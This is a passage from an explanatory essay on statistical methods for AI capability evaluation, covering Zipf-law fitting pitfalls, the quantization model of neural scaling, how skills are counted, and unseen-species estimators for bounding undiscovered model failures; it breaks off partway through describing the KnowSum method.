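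To remove the bias, a researcher would have to consider every order in which the true ranks could have produced the observed counts. Pilgrim and Hills do this for six items with counts of 10, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. Considering all 720 possible orders lowers the best-fitting exponent from 1.27 to 1.16. But the number of orders grows so fast that direct calculation is impractical even for ten items. For larger samples, Pilgrim and Hills simulate data with many candidate exponents and keep those whose results resemble the real counts. This greatly reduces the bias on artificial data, but it still assumes that each draw comes from one simple power law, which is not true of language.

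Another remedy is to split the sample, ranking the items by one part and counting them in the other, so that the errors in rank and frequency are no longer linked. This doesn't correct for items missing from both parts, so the rare items that do appear still get ranks too close to the top.

Corral and colleagues recommend avoiding ranks altogether and fitting the distribution of counts: how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on. If Zipf's law holds with exponent a, the number of items that appear x times is roughly proportional to

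1 / x^γ, with γ = 1 + 1/a

When the rank-frequency exponent a is 1, about four times as many items should appear 10 times as appear 20 times. This conversion from ranks to counts is accurate only for large counts. In simulations, fits to the ranks were inadequate even when the ranks followed a perfect power law, while fits to the counts recovered the exponents with some bias.

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

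Researchers have often claimed to find Zipf's law because their data looked straight on logarithmic axes. A power law produces a straight line on these axes, but small samples from many other distributions can look straight too. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight. Their formal test could not reject the power law for any of the three, although with larger samples it could reject it for the lognormal and the exponential.

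Fitting a straight line to the points by ordinary regression does not help much. *Statistical laws in linguistics* (2015) explains that regression gives every item the same weight, so the many rare items, whose counts are the least reliable, dominate the fit. Clauset and colleagues also tried regression on 10,000 artificial counts with a true exponent γ of 2.5. A line through the histogram gave 1.5. A line through the rank-frequency graph gave 2.570 with a reported error of 0.006, so the estimate was off by more than ten times its reported error, and a researcher would have had no warning.

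They recommend *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the exponent under which the observed data would have been most probable. For m items with counts x₁, x₂ and so on, all at or above a minimum x_min, the estimate is approximately

γ = 1 + m / Σ ln[x_i / (x_min − ½)]

with a standard error of about (γ − 1)/√m. The approximation is good when x_min is at least 6. On the same artificial counts, the exact version of the method gave 2.49. To choose x_min, the researcher tries different values and keeps the one that makes the fitted curve and the data most alike.

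Maximum likelihood finds the best power law even for data that do not follow one, so the researcher also has to check the fit. Clauset and colleagues simulate many samples from the fitted law, refit each one, and count how many lie further from their refitted curve than the real data lie from the original curve. If no more than 10% do, they reject the power law. Otherwise, they use a likelihood ratio to compare it with alternatives such as the lognormal. If the ratio's difference from 1 could be due to chance, the data do not show which distribution fits better.

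They applied this procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws, from earthquakes to book sales. The power law was plausible for 17. But the test ruled out the lognormal for only one of the 24, web traffic at a research laboratory, and the power law did not fit that data set either. The best case for a power law was word frequency in *Moby Dick*, but even there the direct comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive.

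The *Moby Dick* result also provides little information about rare words, because the fitted power law applies only to words that appear at least seven times. These are about 2,960 of the 18,855 distinct words in the data. The fit excludes the other 84%, which are the rarest. Similarly, an evaluator's good fit to common skills may not extend to skills that appeared once or never.

The choice of curve then matters a great deal. Suppose two curves have the same C and a, but one has a cut-off with λ = 1/1,000. At rank 100 their frequencies differ by 10%, which could easily go undetected in a modest sample. At rank 5,000 they differ by a factor of about 150. If the pure power law predicts that a skill at that rank will appear once in 50,000 trials, the curve with the cut-off predicts that it will appear once in 7.4 million.

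### Different processes, the same curve

Even a well-tested curve does not reveal what produced it. In the 1950s, researchers pointed out that someone typing at random would produce words whose frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law. Berman (2025) works through the reasons in *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*. Suppose the typist hits the space bar with probability w and otherwise picks one of m letters with equal probability. There are m^k possible words of length k, and each has probability

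w(1 − w)^(k − 1) / m^k

Each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by m and divides the probability of any one of them by m/(1 − w). Rank therefore grows by a constant factor while frequency falls by another constant factor, which gives a power law with exponent

a = ln[m / (1 − w)] / ln m

If the 26 letters and the space bar are all equally likely, the exponent is about 1.01. The curve is a staircase because the 26 one-letter words are equally common, and each is 27 times as common as any of the 676 two-letter words. But on logarithmic axes the staircase follows a straight line, even though the text has no meaning or grammar.

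Dębowski lists several other explanations of Zipf's law, including preferential attachment, in which items that are already common are more likely to be used again, and concludes that there is no single explanation. In Allegri and colleagues' model, every item has a hidden rate, and an observer counts how often each item appears in a finite sample. If a few rates are high and a great many are low, with the number of items falling as a power of the rate, both Zipf's law and Heaps' law follow, even if the items do not interact and no new ones come into existence. Zipf-like frequencies among an AI model's skills would therefore not show that it builds rare skills out of common ones. Allegri and colleagues leave open why the hidden rates are so uneven.

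The average curve also doesn't show how much samples differ. Mazzolini, Agasso and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alternative routes to universal diversity scaling in component systems* that under simple sampling from one fixed list, the variance in the number of distinct items cannot exceed the average number. In the 1,000-skill example, the number of skills found in a test of 1,000 trials has a standard deviation of about 11, so nearly all such tests would find between 312 and 356 skills.

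Real collections vary far more than this. Mazzolini and colleagues examined 3,034 books, 50,000 Wikipedia articles, 7,137 LEGO sets and the proteins of 8,337 bacteria. In all four cases, the variance in the number of distinct items grew roughly as the square of the average, so the standard deviation remained about the same percentage of the average even in larger samples.

They found two kinds of process that could produce this pattern. In the first, new items make further new items more likely, because the chance that the next item is new is proportional to the number of distinct items so far divided by the sample size. The second is hidden variety, in which each book or LEGO set has its own mix of topics and so its own list of frequencies. For example, LEGO sets with a city theme contain more kinds of brick than Star Wars sets of the same size. Separating the sets by theme did not remove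 the extra variation, perhaps because the themes are too broad, so the data could not rule out either process.

The two are hard to tell apart even by watching a sample grow. If a book has contained many different words so far, more new ones will probably follow, either because using new words leads to using others or because the book covers many topics. Likewise, if the models that have shown the most skills also show the most new ones in further testing, the reason may be that having skills helps a model acquire others, or just that their prompts covered a wider range of topics.

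Hidden variety is likely to matter in AI testing because evaluators choose the prompts. Suppose half of all test suites are narrow and find 250 distinct skills on average in 1,000 trials, while the other half are broad and find 418. The overall average is still 334, but the standard deviation is about 85 instead of 11. If one team tests an old model with a narrow suite and another tests a new model with a broad one, the new model may appear to have gained more than 150 skills even if the two models are the same. Neither team would notice this by repeating its own suite. They would have to run both suites on both models.

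## Whether AI skills follow these distributions

Nobody has shown that an AI model's skills follow Zipf's law or a related curve. One theory predicts a power law for the skills that training text calls for, and experiments on artificial tasks partly support it. Other researchers have found that such curves fit the frequencies of words and board game positions well, and both resemble skills in some ways. These studies measured different kinds of frequency, and it is easy to mistake a result about one kind for evidence about another.

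### Three frequencies

A skill's *training frequency* is how often the training data requires it. Its *use frequency* is how often people ask for it in ordinary use. Its *test frequency* is how often the model shows it in a particular test.

Suppose a quarter of the prompts in a safety test ask for phishing emails, and the model complies 1% of the time. The test frequency of phishing is then one in 400, whatever its frequency elsewhere. With invented numbers for the rest, three skills might compare like this:

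| Skill | Training data | Ordinary use | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a news story | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50,000 | never |
| Summarise a document | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20 | never |
| Write a phishing email | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 400 |

A different skill ranks first in each column. Even if training frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, test frequencies might follow no simple curve, because evaluators choose the prompts and developers train models to refuse some of them. The main theory is about training frequencies, but evaluators see only test frequencies.

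### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, wanted to explain why a language model's loss falls smoothly as models grow, while some individual abilities seem to appear abruptly. They suggested that knowledge and skills come in indivisible pieces, which they called *quanta*, and made three assumptions:

- A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and its performance depends on which ones it has.
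- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.
- The frequencies with which the quanta help to predict text follow a power law.

If k is a quantum's place in the order of usefulness, it helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α + 1), where α is positive. Suppose that each prediction needs only one quantum, and that learning any quantum reduces the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. A model with the first n quanta then has a higher loss only on predictions that need a later one. Adding up the shares of all the later quanta gives a total roughly proportional to n^(−α), so

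L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^(−α)

where L_n is the loss with n quanta and L_∞ the loss with all of them. The total falls smoothly because it averages over a great many small jumps.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss above L_∞ falls as the same power of size. The effect of more data depends on how many examples a model needs before it learns a quantum. If it needs τ examples of each, then D training examples are enough for about

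n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α + 1))

quanta. This is Heaps' law again, with a = α + 1: the number of skills a model learns grows with its training data just as the number an evaluator finds grows with the test. With α = 0.4, ten times as much data gives about 5.2 times as many skills and roughly halves the remaining loss.

In this theory, an ability that needs one quantum emerges abruptly as models grow, while an ability that needs many quanta from different parts of the list improves gradually. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast a future capability if they could estimate how often that capability would help predict the training text.

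*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to cases where developers run short of new text, on the reasoning that repeated passes over the same text add no new rare skills. But a smooth fall in loss does not confirm that skill frequencies follow a power law, because other theories predict the same fall. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives power-law scaling from an exponential distribution of the barriers a network must cross during training, without assuming anything about how often it needs each skill.

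### Experiments on artificial tasks

To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues created data in which the frequencies of 500 subtasks followed a power law with an exponent of 1.4, so α was 0.4. Each input named one subtask and included a string of 100 bits. The network had to predict whether the number of ones among three of those bits was odd or even, and each subtask used its own three bits. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and the fixed training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

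The average loss fell roughly as a power law, while the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. Bigger networks and networks trained on more data learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The results for network size were noisier, which Michaud and colleagues thought might be due to random starting values. Zhao and colleagues later found large differences between seeds in other tasks.

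Under the theory, a subtask that is 100 times rarer should take 100 times as many training steps to learn, but in the experiment it took only about 42 times as many.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out a version of the theory that predicts when each skill will appear. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of skill k after training time T is

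1 / (1 + c e^(−g p_k T))

where p_k is the skill's training frequency, and c and g are the same for all skills. The curve is S-shaped, and a skill with half the frequency follows the same curve at half the speed.

Nam and colleagues trained a network on a single skill to measure how fast it learned, then used that speed to predict how a network would learn five skills whose frequencies fell with rank by an exponent of 1.6. They predicted that the fifth skill would take 13 times as long as the first, and the skills began to appear at about the predicted times. The same approach worked for the amount of data. Each skill needed about 800 examples, which at these frequencies takes a training set of about 1,350 examples for the most common skill and about 17,700 for the fifth. The times at which skills appeared also followed the predicted power of rank in a small transformer, the type of network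 behind most language models.

The predictions were more accurate for the start of learning than for later stages. The real network took longer than predicted to master each skill, and its results varied a lot between runs when the researchers changed its size. A more serious limitation is that Nam and colleagues knew the frequency of every skill and used equally difficult skills that did not depend on one another. For a real capability such as writing an exploit, nobody knows the training frequency, and the skill builds on many others.

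Rarity can be a poor guide to how long a task takes to learn, even with just two simple tasks. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two odd-or-even tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and it began to improve rapidly just after the network had mastered the common one.

Liu and colleagues traced this to the training algorithm. Under the simplest algorithm, each example pushes the parameters independently, and in their simplified model the learning time grew roughly as 1/p. Another algorithm uses only the direction of each push. The common task then determines nearly every direction until the network has learned it. After that, the rare task determines them, however rare it is. Adam, a very common algorithm, falls between the two. Michaud and colleagues used Adam, which may be why their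 networks learned rare subtasks sooner than the theory predicted. A forecast based on training frequency alone could therefore put two skills in the right order but place the rarer one much too late.

### Skills inferred from a small language model

Michaud and colleagues also looked for quanta in the Pythia language models. Loss fell as a power of model size, with α = 0.083, across the six smaller models, but a seventh, larger model did not fit the curve. If the theory is right, quanta frequencies should therefore fall with an exponent of about 1.08.

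To check this, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model, with 19 million parameters, had predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they calculated the gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the prediction. Predictions with similar gradients may rely on the same mechanism, so the researchers used a program to group them. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence, but some did not. When the groups were ranked by size, the curve had a slope of −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000.

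Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the predicted 1.08, but also with very different distributions. With an exponent of 1.04, the 1,000th skill is about 1,300 times rarer than the first, and with 1.44 it is about 21,000 times rarer. When they tried the same method on their artificial subtasks, it gave an exponent of about 1.1, although they knew the true value was 1.4.

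Small counts add to the problem, since 10,000 tokens in 1,000 groups average only ten per group. The method also assigns each token to a single quantum, but the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that those tokens depend on several quanta. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that treating learning as a smooth process might be simpler than assuming that everything comes in discrete pieces.

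This seems to be the closest anyone has come to a rank-frequency curve for an AI model's skills. But the items are groups of predictions that a program inferred from a very small model, rather than tasks scored by whether the model succeeded.

### Positions in board games

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, looked for the same pattern in AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a board game by playing against itself. They counted how often programs of various sizes reached each position in Connect Four and Pentago. The counts followed Zipf's law, with exponents of about 0.8 to 1.0.

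Random play gave a similar curve, because each extra move multiplies the number of possible positions, much as each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words in Berman's random typing. The curve therefore seems to come mainly from the rules of the game and is weak evidence of what the program has learned.

The programs' errors are more informative. In Connect Four, errors increased as positions became rarer, as the quantization model would predict. This is still surprising, because common positions tend to come early in a game, and a conventional search program takes far longer to solve early positions than later ones.

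Other results fit less well. Under the quantization model, errors should be low up to some rank and then jump, but they rose smoothly. Neumann and Gros suggest this is because positions are not independent skills. Learning to block a row of three, for example, helps in thousands of positions, and a single position may call for several skills at once. The derivation for an endless list also requires an exponent above 1, so exponents of 0.8 to 1.0 cannot support its numerical predictions.

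Checkers and Oware did not follow this pattern. Because players remove pieces from the board, many different games end in the same few positions, and some late positions are among the most common. The largest programs played worse than medium-sized ones. In Oware, larger networks did better on late positions but worse on early ones, which matter more, and the largest network's errors on early positions fell during training and then rose again. The quantization model cannot explain this, because it assumes that a larger network keeps everything a smaller one would have learned.

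### Words from six language models

The best recent fit is to the output of widely used language models. In *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), who work for the company Evolutionairy AI, gave 100 prompts to each of six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts came from news, biomedicine, law, computer code and social media, and each model produced between about 77,000 and 236,000 tokens. The researchers split all the text into tokens with the same vocabulary, then fitted curves to each model's output in each field and to its combined output, for a total of 36 fits.

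In 35 of the 36 cases, the Zipf-Mandelbrot law did better than Zipf's law on a measure that penalises it for having an extra adjustable number. The exception, Claude on legal text, was nearly a tie. The exponent s ranged from 0.88 to 1.11, and the constant q from 0.04 to 5.81. The field of the text affected the curve more than the model did, so the curve for GPT-5.1's news writing was closer to the curve for another model's news writing than to the curve for its own code.

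This is good evidence that the top of the curve is flatter than Zipf's law allows. It is weaker evidence for the Zipf-Mandelbrot law, because the only alternative tested was Zipf's law, which is a special case of it. The 36 fits also overlap, since each model's combined output contains the text from the five fields. The measure treats tokens as independent, which they are not, so it probably overstates how certain the differences are.

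Above all, the curve describes tokens rather than skills. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin wanted to use it to spot errors in AI output, but they point out that it cannot detect faulty reasoning expressed in suitable vocabulary. A working exploit and a broken one may contain nearly the same tokens. All six models had also been further trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably, yet their output still fitted the law. A good fit therefore does not show whether a model has a dangerous skill that it usually refuses to show.

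*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) comes closer to a test frequency because it counts models' answers on a test. The task, which psychologists also give to people, is to list words that begin with a given letter. The models' answers fitted power laws with exponents of 1.19 to 1.53, steeper than for people, so the models relied more heavily on a few words. But the test covers only one skill, and the study estimated the exponents by ordinary regression, which can bias them badly.

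### The missing catalogue

There appears to be no published study that fits a rank-frequency law to a catalogue of skills that researchers observed an AI model perform. This applies to dangerous capabilities and to harmless skills alike. Several studies count something similar:

- *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) sorts research papers by the abilities they cover. It found 3,551 papers with strong evidence on the meaning of language and 560 on its use in context. These counts show what researchers study, and a paper can count towards several abilities.
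- *SkVM* (2026) reports downloads of the instruction files that some agent products call skills. On one site, 89% of 89,280 files had fewer than 86 downloads, while a handful had between 10,000 and a million. A download is at best a rough sign of use, and many curves besides a power law have long tails.
- Jones and colleagues found a power-law pattern in the highest elicitation probabilities for a given behaviour. They ranked prompts by how readily they produce that behaviour, which gives no information about how common different skills are.

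For a direct test, researchers would have to fix a list of skills in advance, draw prompts at random from a defined population such as real user requests, and score every output for every skill. They would need to run enough trials to count the rare skills and compare the power law with the lognormal and other curves. They would also have to repeat the analysis with a different list, because the result depends on how they divide the skills.

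### Splitting one skill into ten

Suppose a model writes working attack code in one output in 1,000, and two evaluators score the same outputs. One counts this as a single skill. The other counts ten skills, one for each type of software attacked, and each appears in one output in 10,000.

| Trials | Chance of seeing the broad skill | Narrow skills seen on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.1 |
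| 1,000 | 63% | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 6.3 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 10 |

When the test grows from 1,000 trials to 10,000, the first evaluator will probably report one dangerous capability both times. The second, counting just as accurately, will report about one and then about six, and may conclude that dangerous capabilities are multiplying.

A split can also turn a perfect Zipf curve into a different shape without any change in the model. In the example with 1,000 skills and frequencies proportional to 1/rank, the most common skill appears in 13.4% of outputs. If an evaluator divides it into ten equal parts, each part appears in 1.34%. The skill that was second is now first, and the first eight frequencies are proportional to 1/(r + 1), which is the Zipf-Mandelbrot law with q = 1. The next 11 skills have equal frequencies, and the rest of the old list follows, with each skill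 nine ranks lower than before.

In language, the fit to a power law also depends on what is counted. According to *Cognitive Limits Shape Language Statistics* (2025), the most common single words follow Zipf's law, but sequences of words fit it better and across the whole range. *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law* (2025) reports that the curve for tokens often has several segments with different slopes, and adjusts the vocabulary size until the curve is close to a power law. Skills don't have the boundaries that let researchers agree on where most words begin and end.

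Counting skills becomes even more arbitrary if a combination of basic skills is also a skill. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) notes that scholars have named thousands of language skills, and that it may be impossible to fit the existing formal accounts of them into one framework. The number of combinations of k skills grows roughly as the kth power of the number of basic skills, so 1,000 basic skills form 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion groups of four. An attack on a computer network may well need such a combination, so it could count as one skill, as several, or as one of billions of combinations.

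### Skills that appear together

The simple models treat skills as independent, but many skills depend on each other or tend to appear in the same outputs. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy, in which some quanta build on others, might be more realistic than a list.

Suppose ten dangerous skills each appear in one output in 1,000. If they always appear in different outputs, a test of 1,000 trials will find 6.3 of them on average and usually between four and eight. If they always appear together, because they all need the same knowledge of computer networks, the test has a 37% chance of finding none and a 63% chance of finding all ten. The average and the rank-frequency curve are the same in both cases. But an evaluator who finds none of the skills in one test and all ten in the next will think the model has changed dramatically.

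### Training that ignores frequency

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further, which can make a rare skill common or a common one rare. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy research institute CSIS, notes that training disproportionately improves skills that are easy to check, such as coding. Sun and colleagues' puzzles in an invented language are an extreme case, because they never appeared in training before reinforcement learning and the model ended up solving nearly all of them. Safety training has the opposite effect. The training data may contain many fraudulent emails, but a model that has learned to refuse will rarely write one in a test.

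Developers can also change the frequencies in the data directly. Neumann and Gros describe an experiment in which other researchers trained networks on chess positions. The networks solved more puzzles when all positions appeared equally often in the training data than when they appeared as often as they do in human games.

A model may also learn combinations of skills that never appeared in its training data. Arora and Goyal argue that if there are more combinations of skills than pieces of training text, a model that can handle even 10% of the combinations must have learned some it never saw. Using the usual scaling laws and some simplifying assumptions, they prove that models improve at combinations almost as fast as they improve at the basic skills. A dangerous combination could therefore appear much sooner than its frequency in the training data would suggest.

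A curve fitted to ordinary skills may be badly wrong about dangerous ones, because developers try hardest to suppress dangerous skills. Some dangerous skills, such as finding software flaws, are also easy to check and so easy to improve.

### Rare skills and impossible ones

A power law with no cutoff gives every skill on the list a frequency above zero, which implies that each one will appear in a large enough test. If some of those skills have zero probability, an evaluator who extends the curve will count skills that the model does not have.

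Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, studied how the rare end of a distribution can disappear when one model learns from another's output. If the first model learned from T examples whose frequencies fall with exponent β, it passes on only about the

T^(1/β)

commonest items. With a million examples and an exponent of 1.5, that is roughly 10,000 items. Once the second model has learned those, more output from the first does not help.

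The researchers found the same loss in an experiment. They trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task in which each divisor acts as a separate skill and large divisors are rare. A model trained on the transformer's answers failed to learn some divisors that a model trained on correct answers learned. In theory, adding even a small share of original data eventually restores the missing skills, but only after a long plateau as training data grows, so the skills would seem to emerge suddenly.

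A power law can still fit well after such losses, so a good fit does not rule them out. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained a Llama 2 model on its own output. After ten rounds, the number of distinct words had fallen by about half, from 28,412 to 14,209, and the Zipf exponent had fallen from 1.07 to 0.82, yet a power law still fitted better than a lognormal or an exponential curve.

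An answer's probability may also be zero only under certain settings. Many systems choose each token from a shortlist of the most likely ones. If a harmful answer has to begin with a token outside the shortlist, its probability is exactly zero, and no number of trials with those settings will produce it. But the model still gives that token a small probability before the system discards it, so anyone with their own copy of the model can remove the shortlist and make the answer possible, though rare.

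## Estimating the skills that have not yet been seen

An evaluator can learn something about unseen skills from the counts of the rarest skills that did appear, without fitting a curve. Biologists call this kind of estimation the *unseen-species problem*. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) reproduces Corbet's table, which lists 118 species caught once, 74 caught twice, 44 caught three times, and so on. A species caught only once could easily have been missed, so finding many such species suggests that many others were missed.

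### What single sightings reveal

Take a test of n independent trials, each showing one kind of behaviour. Set one trial aside and ask whether it would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. It would have been new only if its kind appeared exactly once in the whole test. Doing this for every trial gives the share that would have been new:

f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once. This is the *Good-Turing estimate* of the *missing mass*, the total probability of all kinds not yet seen. The missing mass is also the chance that the next trial shows something new.

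The algebra gives the same answer. If kind j has probability p_j, it appears exactly once with probability n p_j (1 − p_j)^(n − 1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives

Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^(n − 1)

which is the average missing mass after n − 1 trials. After n trials the missing mass is slightly smaller, so the estimate is a little too high on average, by at most 1/n.

In the invented table of 1,000 outputs, two skills, exploiting a software flaw and forging a certificate, appeared once each. The estimated chance that the next output shows a skill missing from the table is therefore 2/1,000, or 0.2%. In the example with 1,000 skills that follow Zipf's law, about 209 skills appear once in 1,000 trials, which gives an estimate of 20.9%, close to the true 21%.

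A single test can be further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with confidence 1 − γ, the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n)

At 95% confidence, the error bound is 16 percentage points for 1,000 trials and 1.6 for 100,000. The bound holds for every possible distribution, so the actual error is usually much smaller. But with 1,000 trials, the bound alone does not rule out a missing mass of 16% when the estimate is 0.2%.

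The estimate also depends on how the evaluator divides behaviours into kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that treating paraphrases as separate kinds increases the number of kinds seen only once, which raises the estimate. A single sighting is also weak evidence of how reliably a system handles a situation, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adds up the probability of all situations that a test covered fewer than a chosen number of times, including those it never covered.

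### How much, how many and how common

The missing mass is easily confused with the number of unseen kinds and with the *largest unseen probability*, the frequency of the most common kind that the test missed. In the 1,000-skill example, the missing mass of 21% is spread over 666 unseen skills, and the most common of these typically has a frequency of only about 0.3%.

The same missing mass can describe very different situations:

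| Unseen kinds | Frequency of each | Missing mass | Appearances of each in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 0.1 |

For safety, the largest unseen probability may matter most. If a model gives usable help with a weapon in one output in 1,000, people will see it often enough to notice it, repeat it and tell others. Ten thousand oddities that each turn up once in ten million uses are harder to exploit. The missing mass matters more when any new failure would be harmful.

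### The commonest behaviour still unseen

If a behaviour named in advance never appears in 1,000 trials, the upper bound on its frequency is about 0.3%. This bound does not hold for all unseen behaviours at once. If 500 behaviours each had a frequency of 0.3%, the test would have a 5% chance of missing each one, and would miss about 25 of them.

Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, start from a simple correction. If there are M possible kinds and the evaluator accepts a risk α of being wrong, each kind gets a share α/M of that risk, and the bound on the largest unseen probability becomes

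ln(M/α) / n

For 500 kinds, 1,000 trials and a 5% risk, the bound is 0.92%. The number of kinds makes little difference, since a million would raise the bound only to 1.7%. But M has to include the kinds the test found. An evaluator who counted only the unseen ones would be using the results to choose which kinds to correct for, and the bound could fail more often than the 5% allowed.

Nobody has a complete list of what an AI model might do, so M is usually unknown. Colombi and colleagues prove that if the list has no limit, no valid bound can depend only on the number of trials and the confidence level. Their alternative also uses the average number of kinds that appear per trial. If that average is one, their formula gives a 95% bound of about 0.80% after 1,000 trials and 0.10% after 10,000. They assume that kinds occur independently, which is doubtful for skills that rely on the same knowledge.

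They also tested using the missing mass to decide when to stop sampling. The simulated surveys aimed to find every species present in at least 0.5% of samples. A rule from ecology ends sampling once the species already found account for an estimated 99% of individuals. In most communities without a long tail of rare species, this rule almost always ended sampling before all the target species had been found, and in one community it missed around 10% of them. In a community with a long tail, it continued sampling far longer than necessary. Rules based on the largest unseen probability kept the risk of stopping too early at or below 5%.

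Labelling errors made the ecological rule perform worse because each misidentified animal created a false species seen once. With enough such errors, sampling under the rule never stopped. An automated judge that creates new labels for ordinary outputs would cause the same problem in an AI evaluation.

### The chance of meeting a new failure

Software developers face a similar choice between releasing a program and testing it further. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, treat each report from a trial user as a draw from the user population and each distinct defect as a kind. Their bound on the chance that a user will meet an undiscovered defect is the number of defects reported once divided by the number of reports, which is again the Good-Turing estimate. They argue that the bound is conservative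 because some defects reported once are ordinary known defects and not signs of further unknown ones.

The estimate is slightly too high on average, but it can be too low in any one sample. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true value was 27.7%. The estimate was at or above the true value in only 53% of samples, so a developer who used it as an upper limit would have been wrong nearly half the time. With 100 reports, it was at or above the true value in 89% of samples.

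The bound needs records of how many users met each defect, but public bug lists often have one entry per defect, however many people it affected. The bound also gives a cosmetic glitch the same weight as a crash, and it applies only to the program as tested. Suppose 10% of users hit a known defect that stops them from continuing. Once the developer fixes it, those users may reach another defect that nobody could have reported before. Similarly, if an AI agent always fails at a login page, evaluators can't observe what it would do after logging in.

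A developer who stops testing as soon as the estimate looks low will get too favourable a figure, as with the bound from a null result. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the missing mass of failures that remains valid whenever testing stops. The method works like a betting game in which a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below, say, 10%. Each session without a new kind of failure brings a small win, and each session with one brings a larger loss. As long as the chance is really 10% or more, the odds are not in the gambler's favour, and the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The developer can stop testing once the gambler has $20. Early sessions reveal many new kinds of failure and would ruin the gambler, so the method spreads the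 stake over bets that start at different times.

They tried this on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, in which a judge model had sorted the failures into 538 categories. When they drew sessions at random, they needed 3,045 on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. This is a modest assurance for so much testing, since at most 1,033 of the sessions contained a failure and the chance could not have been much above 21% to begin with. They needed so many sessions because the failures were so varied, with fewer than two failed sessions per category on average.

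Checking every session for failures also takes a lot of work. When an imperfect automated labeller did most of the checking, the number of reliable labels needed fell to 896, but the number of sessions needed rose to 8,943. In all versions, the tested tasks must resemble those in real use, or differ from them in a known way.

### Forecasting the number of new kinds

Corbet's question was about the number of new species, which is harder to estimate than the missing mass. Suppose a kind appears λ times on average in the first sample. The chance that it is absent from this sample and present in another one t times as large is

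e^(−λ) (1 − e^(−tλ))

Writing the second factor as a series and adding up over all kinds gives the *Good-Toulmin estimate* of the number of new kinds:

t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − …

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen twice, and so on. For another two years of trapping, t = 1, and Corbet's table gives 118 − 74 + 44 − … = 75 new species.

For another four years (t = 2), the same table gives an estimate of 8,388 new species, although it lists only 435. Leaving out the last column, the six species caught 15 times, changes the estimate to −188,220. The formula is right on average, but when t is above 1, the powers of t magnify every chance variation in the counts.

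*Smoothed* estimators shrink the later terms. One version multiplies the term for kinds seen s times by the probability that k independent attempts, each with a 1/(t + 1) chance of success, produce at least s successes, so terms with s greater than k disappear. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that smoothed estimators work for every distribution as long as t is small compared with ln n, and that no other method can do so for substantially larger t. When error is expressed as a fraction of the largest possible number of new kinds, their worst-case squared error is roughly n^(−1/t), compared with 1/4 for always guessing half that number.

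To go further, a researcher has to assume something about the rare kinds. Favaro and Naulet (2021), in *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations*, assume that their frequencies follow a power law. With the same assumption, Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, recommends a very simple forecast. If a sample contains S distinct kinds, the number of new ones is about

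S [(1 + t)^(f₁/S) − 1]

This fails badly if the list of kinds is finite. In the 1,000-skill example, 334 skills were seen, 209 of them only once. From these counts, the formula predicts about 5,600 new skills in the next 99,000 trials, but only 666 remain unseen.

### KnowSum

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a smoothed estimator to language models. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

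1. Query the model many times.
2. Check the answers against outside sources and discard invalid ones.
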